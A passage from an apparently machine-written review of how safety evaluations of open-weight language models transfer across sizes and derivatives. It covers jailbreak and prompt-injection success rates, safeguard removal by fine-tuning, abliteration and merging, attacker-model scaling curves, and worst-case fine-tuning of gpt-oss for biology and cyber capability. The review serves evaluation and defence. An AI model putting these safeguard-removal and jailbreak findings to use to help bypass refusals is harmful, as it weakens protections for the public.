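In both families, the extra training generally increases compliance more in larger models. The increase is smaller for Llama 70B than for the next smaller Llama model because the 70B model already complied with 18% of requests as published. Qwen 0.5B had few safeguards to lose, and its compliance and accuracy both fell after the extra training.

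Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing only the published version of a model gives a misleading picture of misuse. This is especially clear in the Qwen results, where the 1.5B model has the most usable dangerous capability as published and the 32B model has the least, but the 32B model has the most without safeguards.

The product probably understates the effect of size. Random guessing would answer 25% of the questions correctly, and correcting for it lowers the range of Qwen's knowledge scores from 51–84% to 35–79%, with the largest drops in the small models. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding someone through a procedure, and small models are probably worse at the harder task. The extra training also damaged small models more, lowering the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 22 points in Llama 1B and 5 points in Llama 405B.

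The Llama models also came from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so some of the differences between sizes may be due to the release rather than the size. Both families date from 2024, and two families are too few to establish a general rule.

### Where size predicts refusals

As published, larger models tend to refuse more, but the trend is too weak to predict how a particular model will behave. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and used another model to judge whether each response violated medical ethics. The robot had only 11 skills, so carrying out an instruction took little competence, and the violation rate mostly measures compliance.

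Among the 46 open-weight models, larger ones tended to have fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that every larger model did better than every smaller one. Newer models also tended to have fewer violations, and that correlation was stronger, at −0.46. The 46 included 14 medical fine-tunes, which were no safer overall than their general-purpose counterparts.

Nakao and Takemoto separated the effects of size and release date by fitting both together on 45 of these models. Among models of the same age, a model one standard deviation larger, on a logarithmic scale, had a violation rate 10.5 points lower, while being one standard deviation newer lowered the rate by 13.0 points among models of the same size.

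The same fit would poorly predict the violation rate of an untested model. For a model of average size and age, it predicts a rate of 69%. The unexplained variance is 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points, so around 95% of such models would have rates between 40% and 98%.

Model family made no measurable difference once the fit included size and release date, even though all 17 Llama models had violation rates above 60%, including those with 70B parameters. The Llama releases in the study dated from 2024, while Qwen and Gemma also had releases from 2025 and 2026, so the study can't fully separate the effect of being a Llama model from the effect of being an older release. Nakao and Takemoto call the result suggestive because the fit covered only four families.

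Among small models, how safety changes with size depends heavily on the attack. Jaiswal and colleagues tested prompt injection, in which the attacker's text tells the model to disregard its instructions. It worked 31 to 71% of the time on the four models below 2B parameters and never on the six between 3B and 7B. Some of those zero rates are doubtful, because Phi-3 and Mistral often returned nothing and the researchers counted empty replies as safe.

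The Llama trend reversed on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful replies to 36 of 73 prompts, and the 1B model to only 7. The 1B model timed out more often, but among completed runs the rates were still 69% for the 3B model and 17% for the 1B model. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that safety does not rise steadily with size. Their main evidence is that 4B models resisted prompt injection better than 1B and 1.7B models, which is consistent with a steady rise. The Llama jailbreak result supports their argument better.

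A larger model may be more vulnerable to a complicated jailbreak because it can follow the instructions. *HARC* (2026) gives this explanation for its finding that larger models complied more with jailbreaks before they received HARC's safety training. One code-based attack succeeded 69% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B. A very small model may look safe only because it loses track of the instructions.

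### Why families differ

Models of nearly the same size can have very different refusal rates. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and DeepSeek-R1-7B with 29.7%. The Llama model also refused 11.1% of harmless requests, compared with 0.3% for the DeepSeek model. Models of very different sizes can also be about equally safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models from 3B to 235B parameters and ranked both gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B among the three safest.

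These differences come largely from post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers decide how many refusal examples to include, how to treat borderline requests and when to stop training. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that parameter count had no effect on how often models refused politically sensitive prompts, and attributed the differences to developers' explicit safety training. Llama 3.1 refused more often than OLMo 7B or any of the larger models.

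Distillation is another cause, and it can affect some members of a family and not others. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of distillation cut the robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. The score measures whether small changes in wording disrupt ordinary language tasks, so it is only weak evidence about refusals. But the drop shows how much a training method can change a model without changing its size.

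Whether larger models are safer also depends on the harm being measured. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a comparison of two Qwen2.5 models that accept images. The 72B model relied on misleading shortcuts in the text far less than the 7B model did (4.7% against 27.5%), but it was more sycophantic about images (95.3% against 72.4%), meaning that it more often agreed with the user at the expense of the truth.

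### The attacker's capability

Many jailbreak tests use one language model to attack another, so the result depends on both. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first removed the attackers' safeguards so that these models wouldn't refuse to help with an attack. For each pair, they recorded the highest success rate among four kinds of attack, with up to 25 attempts per request.

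They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test. Let *a* be the attacker's score, *t* the target's score and *S* the attack success rate. The function logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] turns a proportion into a number that can take any value. Their typical curve is

logit(*S*) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79

Suppose the attacker scores 62%, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study. The curve gives these success rates:

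| Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|
| 45% | 60% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |

If an evaluator uses the same attacker model on every size in a family, the larger models may look safer because the attacker model is too weak for them. A real attacker could use a stronger model, perhaps the largest in the same family. Evaluators should therefore repeat part of the test with the strongest attacker model available and report which one produced each result.

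The curve does not fit every attack. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a 93% success rate against Mistral Large-2, a much more capable model. That is far higher than the curve predicts, perhaps because GPT-3.5 Turbo used ready-made strategies or because it also graded the results.

The three Llama 2 models, from 7B to 70B, and Llama-3-8B were also much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

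### What scaling fits can predict

A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's performance and its size or the computation used to train it. Researchers measure models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict performance at another size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these laws as empirical patterns that are not mathematically guaranteed to continue beyond the models tested.

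This works fairly well for safety probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag harmful content. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families. They define a probe's error *E* as one minus the probability that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. For seven Qwen2.5 models tested on recognising false statements, the error with plenty of training data followed

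*E* = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22)

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling in size cuts the error by about 14%. At 72B the formula gives 0.059, and the measured error was 0.056.

Wu and Wei then fitted their laws to the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. Across six tasks and three families, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. Predictions improved when the fit included more sizes. For Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 when it used six. But 0.02 is about a third of the 72B model's error, so even a prediction that close can be quite imprecise in relative terms.

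A fit of error against model size from one family does not transfer to another. Doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.86 in Qwen2.5 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. Even the two Qwen releases differ, so an old fit can't simply be reused for a new release.

An observational scaling law replaces model size with scores on general benchmarks, so that models from different families can share a fit even if some developers get more capability from the same number of parameters. The attack-success curve of Panfilov and colleagues is one example. When fitted to Qwen2.5 targets, it also predicted attack success well on newer closed models from OpenAI and Google. It did badly on the early Llama models because a general benchmark does not measure how much safety training a model has had.

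Knowledge changes more regularly with model size than refusal does because the two come from different stages of training. Models in a release often learn from much the same pretraining data, and a larger model absorbs more of it. Refusals depend on later training, which a developer can change for each model. Wu and Wei avoided this source of variation by using base models and training every probe in the same way. Dombrowski and colleagues measured biology knowledge at 83% in Llama-3.1-70B and 82% in Llama-3.3-70B, which are the same size, but the first complied with 39% of harmful biology requests and the second with 18%.

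Even a regular trend can give wrong predictions for large models if the tested models are all small. Canale studied the effort needed to correct a model's faults and proved that the fastest-growing part of that effort can go unnoticed in small models. Suppose a model with *N* billion parameters needs 10√*N* + *N* corrections. A 1B model needs 11 and a 4B model needs 24. A power law through those two points predicts about 320 corrections at 400B, but the formula gives 600. The prediction is too low because the second term grows from one eleventh of the total at 1B to two thirds at 400B.

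### Which sizes to test

Predicting a size that lies between two tested ones is called interpolation, and it is generally safer than predicting beyond the largest. The results of Dombrowski and colleagues allow a simple check. Leave out one middle size, draw a straight line between its two neighbours on a logarithmic size scale, and compare the line with the measured value. For biology, the published models give these results:

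| Size left out | Knowledge: predicted | Measured | Compliance: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 65% | 66% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 8B | 71% | 73% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 70B | 80% | 82% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61% | 67% | 61% | 75% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 75% | 47% | 43% |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 81% | 29% | 20% |

Estimating a model's score from neighbouring sizes gives an average error of 2 points for knowledge and 9 for compliance. The most serious error is for Llama 70B, where the estimate is 2% compliance and the actual figure is about 18%. An evaluator who had tested only the 8B and 405B models would have missed the higher compliance at 70B.

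A reasonable rule is therefore to interpolate knowledge but test refusals at every size.

- **Test fully:** the largest member, the most used member, and any member with different post-training, such as a distilled model or one from a later release.
- **Test refusals briefly:** every other size. If a model complies with more than three of 50 harmful requests, give it the full test. This would catch a model with 18% compliance about 99% of the time and send a model with 2% compliance for unnecessary testing about 2% of the time.
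- **Interpolate:** knowledge and other measures of capability, but only between tested sizes with the same architecture and release. At least one tested size in the middle should confirm the line. If an estimate is close to a safety threshold, test that size directly.

An evaluator should report interpolated figures as estimates, with a margin based on a check like the one above. For these two families, a margin of about 6 points would have covered all the knowledge errors.

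The rule saves only a little work for Qwen3.5. The five dense models and the three mixture-of-experts models need separate lines, and all eight need at least the brief refusal test. For capability, an evaluator could test the dense models at 0.8B, 4B and 27B and, if the 4B result fits the line, estimate the 2B and 9B models. The mixture-of-experts group has only three sizes, so all of them need testing. That leaves six capability tests instead of eight, and the two skipped tests are among those that need the least compute.

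## Testing ordinary modified copies

Most people who modify an open-weight model want it to do a particular job better or run on cheaper hardware. Their changes can still make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and they may not notice, because they usually check only how well it does the job.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and both models then gave more harmful replies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists several later confirmations, including one in which a Llama 2 model became less safe after training on school maths problems. A study by He and colleagues found that examples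 with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduced safety the most. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies reporting that as few as 100 harmless examples can be enough to make a model less safe. A filter for toxic text can't catch such examples because they contain nothing toxic.

Fraser and colleagues also measured how much the loss varies. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each collection, using versions that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which control the randomness in training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. In all four combinations of model and data, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of 440 harmful requests than the original. But copies trained in the same way differed, and after four passes through Dolly, one copy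 of Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models become less safe after fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it learned earlier. It found higher attack success rates in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on maths, sentiment or code data. Qi and colleagues (2025) argued that refusals are fragile because they depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A small change to those tokens can be enough to make the model start complying. *DataShield* (2026) found that fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests but had become more willing to comply with requests in general.

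An experiment by Fraser and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They kept the questions in each collection but replaced the answers with Llama's own, then fine-tuned Llama on them using the same training method. The model became only slightly less safe, and one version was briefly safer than the original, so training does little damage by itself. The absence of refusals in the examples cannot alone explain the damage either, since Llama's own answers to harmless questions presumably contained few refusals. The damage seems to come from answers that differ in content or style from what the model would have written, which fits the forgetting explanation fairly well.

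### Fine-tunes that people have published

In these experiments, researchers chose the training data. People who publish fine-tunes on Hugging Face use many kinds of data and often add safety examples, so their models might do better or worse. In November 2026, Han and Takahashi reported results for nine Llama-3.2-1B models and five Qwen3-1.7B models, all hand-picked from a shortlist of well-documented ones.

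Two of the 14 models are the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, which served as the reference, and one is Meta's base model. The other 11 are derivatives, of which one had its refusals deliberately removed and another was deliberately trained on harmful data. The table shows how many points each model lost, on a 100-point scale, compared with the instruction-tuned model in its family. A negative number is an improvement.

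| Model | Purpose | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | None (no later training) | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama Aegis | Conversation, with content-safety data | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama v2-FC | Tool use | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama code-instruct | Coding | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 |
| Llama CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 |
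| Llama Abliterated | Refusals removed | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama APIGen | Tool use, with safety data | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama Vikhr | General instructions | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen Sushi-Coder | Coding | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen hh_harmful | Harmful data | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen DynaGuard | Checking other models' text | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| Qwen FC | Tool use | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 |

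The type of fine-tune does not predict the loss well. One coding model lost 3 points on harmful requests and the other lost 13. The tool-use models ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 18, but the one that gained also refused far more harmless requests, so it had probably become more reluctant in general. A safety note on the model's page did not help much in predicting the loss either. Aegis, whose training data came from a content-safety collection, lost more than any other Llama derivative.

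Modification may not have made Aegis less safe, though. Han and Takahashi also measured how much each model's weights in one middle layer differed from those of the instruction-tuned model. The difference was 18.3% for Aegis and the Llama coding model, the same as for Meta's base model, and between 0.9% and 3.8% for the other five Llama derivatives. Aegis and the coding model therefore probably started from the base model, which refused few requests. Compared with the base model, Aegis is 3 points safer on harmful requests and the coding model is 14 points safer.

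Han and Takahashi report a headline average loss of 4.9 points for Llama, but they counted the base model as a fine-tune. Without the base model, the two models probably derived from it and the model with its refusals removed, the remaining four Llama models lost an average of 0.6 points. The Qwen models gained an average of 0.7 points.

The test may also have missed some accidental losses, since even the model whose refusals had been deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points. That drop was probably small because every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. The grading was also noisy. All three grading models gave the same label to only 22% of replies.

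Of the nine ordinary fine-tunes, which exclude the base model and the two deliberately unsafe models, six were less safe than the instruction-tuned model on harmful requests and three were safer. The nine are not a random sample, and even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the share of fine-tunes that are less safe would run from 30% to 93%. The study is still good evidence that published fine-tunes of the same model differ widely in safety. Fine-tunes of larger models also differed widely, although the average changes were small, with a gain of 1.4 points across four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and a loss of 2.3 points across four of Qwen3.5-27B.

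Medical fine-tunes show a similar spread. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. Seven broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. Across all 14, the average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45). The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe at 4B and safer at 27B. A hospital choosing one of these models therefore can't judge its safety from the average change.

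### Quantised copies

Models quantised to 8 bits mostly keep their refusals, as one might expect, because quantisation changes every weight only slightly and doesn't involve training the model to behave differently. At 4 bits, how well refusals survive depends on the quantisation method.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared quantised copies of six models of up to about 7B parameters. In GGUF format names, the number after the Q is the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q4_K_M is a 4-bit format. AWQ and GPTQ, two other 4-bit methods, use sample text to decide how to round the weights. The table gives the largest change in refusals, in either direction, according to the main grading model.

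| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusals (points) | Copies that failed the study's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

Ordinary quality checks would have missed many of the failures. In nine copies, quality held steady or improved while refusal rates fell by at least 12 points. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate on the study's direct refusal test fell 68 points even though its answers scored 8 points higher for similarity to reference answers.

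Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3B to 4B parameters and found that 4-bit quantisation can also make a model refuse more. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. On the same prompts, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

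Qwen2.5-3B did change in a different test, in which Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The 4-bit copy produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was larger, at 19 percentage points, though the interval was wide, from 6 to 33. An evaluator who used only one of the two tests would have missed one of the two changes.

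To find out why the models changed, Kaya altered the original weights by random amounts as large as the rounding errors. These changes raised or lowered refusals by a few points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of errors in a copy, not from their size, and the number of bits alone can't predict it.

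The two studies disagree about AWQ, possibly because they used different software and prompts. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed neither that drop nor the increase in refusals seen with the default 4-bit method. A result for one AWQ copy may therefore not hold for another. The studies agree on Q4_K_M, which changed refusals little in both. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), who studied how quantisation methods affect safety and reliability, also found no single best method at 4 bits for Llama and Mistral models.

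### Merges

The simplest way to add a skill by merging is to take the difference between a specialist model and the model it came from, and add some of that difference to the original weights:

merged = original + *λ* × (specialist − original)

A *λ* of 0 leaves the original model unchanged, and a *λ* of 1 produces the specialist. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges using three original models, two specialists for each, four merging methods and five values of *λ*.

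Merging in a maths specialist did not make Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B less safe on 400 plain harmful requests. Their attack success rates fell, from 20% to as low as 9% for Qwen and from 17% to 7% for Llama, although Ma and colleagues attribute most of this to grading errors on copyright requests. Mistral-7B's rate started at 48%, and every maths merge raised it. Safety depended on which models were merged and hardly at all on the merging method. When one of them was a model without refusals, the attack success rate reached 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama.

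Ma and colleagues found that jailbreak attacks succeeded far more often against Qwen merges than Llama merges, although the two had looked about equally safe before the attacks. With the most effective of six public jailbreak templates, 66 to 76% of attacks succeeded against Qwen's maths merges and 22 to 24% against Llama's. Another attack, which searches automatically for text that breaks a refusal, raised the success rate against the original Qwen model from 24% to 48% but barely changed Llama's. The merges evidently inherited the weakness from Qwen. These attacks covered only 50 requests, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

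Merging can also preserve one safety skill and destroy another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreaks and another to rate medical requests on a four-level scale of harm. The first copy refused 88% of jailbreaks, and merges of the two still refused 81 to 85%. The second copy rated 77% of requests correctly, but no merge rated more than 13% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Training on refusals had changed the weights four to five times as much as training on ratings did, so it dominated the merges. All these merges would have passed a test of refusals alone, even if they were meant for a product that needed the ratings.

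### Adapters

An adapter can weaken a model's refusals even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. All the fine-tunes in Fraser and colleagues' experiments were LoRA adapters. An adapter produces no output on its own, so an evaluator has to test it together with the model, at the precision people will use.

Keeping the changes in a separate adapter makes them easier to repair. *SafeMERGE* (2025) restored safety in Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on maths or medical questions by merging only some of the adapter's layers with safer ones. One repaired Llama-3.1 model was less harmful than the original and solved 78.5% of the maths problems, more than the unrepaired fine-tune. Han and Takahashi made an adapter that strengthens refusals in any fine-tune of the same model. It raised the Llama-3.2-1B models' average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, but on Qwen3.5-27B it also lowered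 acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 points. Repaired models therefore need to be tested again on both harmful and harmless requests.

### Distilled models

A distilled model derives from both a starting model and a teacher, and it picks up some of the teacher's behavior. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning determined whether DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B model would refuse. The same pattern appeared in the distilled Qwen-7B model. Since the two models started from different families, the pattern probably came from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

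A model can become less safe after training on a safe teacher's answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes this happening to students trained on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that students magnify a teacher's small weaknesses. Ordinary forgetting could also be responsible, because distilling harmless answers has a similar effect. In experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, distilling harmless answers into a Gemma student raised its attack success rate on one test by 35 points. For a Qwen student, the reported increases were 0.1 points in one case and 13 points in another, where training used the chat template.

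Training a model on another model's text sometimes makes it safer. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B model gained 25.3% in safety after training on text from Qwen3-8B, but every such pairing made the student worse at reasoning. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that, among DeepSeek's distilled models, the 32B Qwen model was generally the best at refusing and the 1.5B Qwen model gave the most harmful replies. Testing one distilled size is therefore not enough to show how safe the others are, even though they share a teacher.

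### Does a parent's result transfer?

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that access to AI models should depend on how capable the models are. They argue that testing a published model "says little about its derivatives", citing earlier studies of deliberate attacks, such as one that undid the safety training of a 70B Llama 2 model for less than $200.

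Those studies prove that a parent can pass an evaluation that some of its derivatives would fail. Because the attackers chose changes that would remove the refusals, the studies do not show that the parent's result is a poor predictor of how ordinary derivatives behave. Toh and Jain did not measure any derivatives. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 support their claim for refusals but not for knowledge.

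*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-tuned models with their base models in proportions from 10 to 90%. As the share of the base model grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level. But Qwen2.5-7B's score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, stayed between 60 and 62%. This fits Casper and colleagues' point that models learn most of their knowledge in pretraining and that it is hard to remove afterwards. A parent's score for dangerous knowledge is therefore a reasonable estimate for most derivatives. It will be too low if the new training data cover the dangerous subject, and too high if the change has damaged the model. Such damage may be common, since the larger fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested lost 8 to 13 points on general knowledge and reasoning.

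Refusals are much less predictable. On harmful requests, the nine ordinary fine-tunes in that study score an average of 7 points above or below the instruction-tuned model in their family. The Llama and Qwen instruction-tuned models scored 55.8 and 64.0, only 8 points apart, so a fine-tune's family is a poor predictor of how safe it is. For 8-bit copies, the parent's result is a good predictor, with changes of about 1 point in Kaya's tests and less than 3 in Kadadekar's.

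A parent model's weaknesses seem more likely than its strengths to carry over to its derivatives. Qwen's merges inherited its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and traits can also pass between models that share a starting point, as the experiment with the teacher model that preferred owls showed. A derivative will probably fail a test its parent failed, unless somebody has fixed the problem, and it may also fail a test its parent passed.

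Inspecting a derivative's weights is no substitute for testing it. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing, but whether that direction has moved is not a reliable sign of whether a derivative is safe. Kadadekar found that it had barely moved in any of the AWQ and GPTQ copies examined, including those that had stopped refusing. Han and Takahashi found only a weak relation between its movement and the overall loss of refusal in fine-tunes. Kaya found that quantisation pushed a model's activity along the direction even in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

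### A short test for a derivative's maker

People who publish a modified model rarely have the resources to repeat a full evaluation. A paired comparison with the original model takes far fewer resources and shows whether a full evaluation is necessary.

1. **Choose the parent.** Use the exact file the work started from, at its original precision. For a fine-tune of a base model, add the instruction-tuned member of the same size, because users will expect similar refusals. Compare a merge with each of its ingredients, and a distilled model with both its starting model and its teacher.
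2. **Choose the prompts.** About 400 harmful requests, half of them plain and half written as jailbreaks, and 200 harmless requests that resemble them would be a reasonable set. It should cover the derivative's own subject and languages. Fraud and political campaigning deserve extra prompts, since *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) found many harmful replies on both subjects in fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models.
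3. **Use the product's own system prompt.** MedGemma 4B refused 7% of harmless instructions in the hospital tests, but 96% after Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly.
4. **Measure the noise.** Run an 8-bit copy of the parent on the same prompts. In one of Kaya's tests, the 8-bit copies received a different label from the original on 3 to 10% of prompts, although their overall rates hardly changed. Individual changed answers are therefore not evidence of a loss.
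5. **Check the grades.** Have a person read the pairs of replies that received different grades, and a random sample of the rest.

Kaya treated two models as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference between them fell between −5 and +5 points. Kadadekar set the threshold for a dangerous loss at 10 points, which is too lenient for a model that starts with a compliance rate of 2%. Five points is a workable limit for most derivatives.

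| 90% interval for the rise in harmful compliance | What to do |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 5 points | Keep the parent's result and publish the comparison with it |
| Includes 5 points | Double the number of prompts, and run a full evaluation if the interval still includes 5 |
| Entirely above 5 points | Run a full evaluation |

Suppose the parent complies with 40 of 400 harmful requests and the derivative with 60. Only the derivative complies with 30 of the requests, and only the parent with 10. The rise is 5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 7.6, so the maker should test another 400 prompts. If the proportions stay the same, the interval narrows to between 3.2 and 6.8, and the derivative needs a full evaluation.

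The limit is too loose for the most serious harms. A single reply in which a derivative gives usable help with a biological weapon, where its parent refused, is enough to justify a full evaluation of that subject once a person confirms it. Developers who train on security or biology data should also repeat the capability tests, whether or not the model's refusals change.

The maker has to run all these tests on the file that people will download. A second fine-tune from the same recipe could differ by 9 points, as the two Llama copies did, and another 4-bit copy made with different software could differ by more.

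## Testing what a model can do without its safeguards

Nobody can run even a short test on all of the roughly 170,000 Qwen derivatives, and the people most likely to cause serious harm won't publish theirs. To assess deliberate misuse, an evaluator can instead take the family's most capable model, remove its safeguards, train it further on the dangerous subject and measure how much help it can then give. If this worst-case version is still too weak to matter, other derivatives probably are too.

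An evaluator who removes a model's safeguards and tests the modified copy shows that a derivative can be at least as dangerous as that copy. The result is usually called a ceiling, but people could make other derivatives, so it is a ceiling only if the evaluator worked as hard and as skilfully as any attacker would.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that usable capability without safeguards generally rose with model size. The result for the largest model in a family should therefore also set an upper limit for smaller models with similar training. A coding model may need its own test because its training differs.

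Attackers often don't have to tamper with a model themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open text models modified specifically to disable safeguards. Yet in March 2026, the researchers knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

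Before releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

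The researchers first trained the model not to refuse requests. It then refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability. Next, they tried to make it more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string.

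The comparison models were three open ones (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly from the loss of refusals | Small gains, within the margin of error |
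| Compared with o3 | One point better on one in-house test, worse on the rest | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open models | Similar or slightly better on most tests | Not tested |

SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run further biology tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The modified model did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

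In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. gpt-oss failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which probably explains why specialised training helped so little. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either domain. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

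Wallace and colleagues strengthened gpt-oss but not the three open models they compared it with. This makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was, which is the safer error in a release decision. But they may have underestimated its absolute capability, because they used fairly simple agent software and their cybersecurity training set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

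### What later releases have overtaken

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was well below the High level in cybersecurity, and that the best models struggled to carry out complex attacks from start to finish. Open-weight models have since become more capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, can independently build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

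*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises measurements in which GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, managed 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none.

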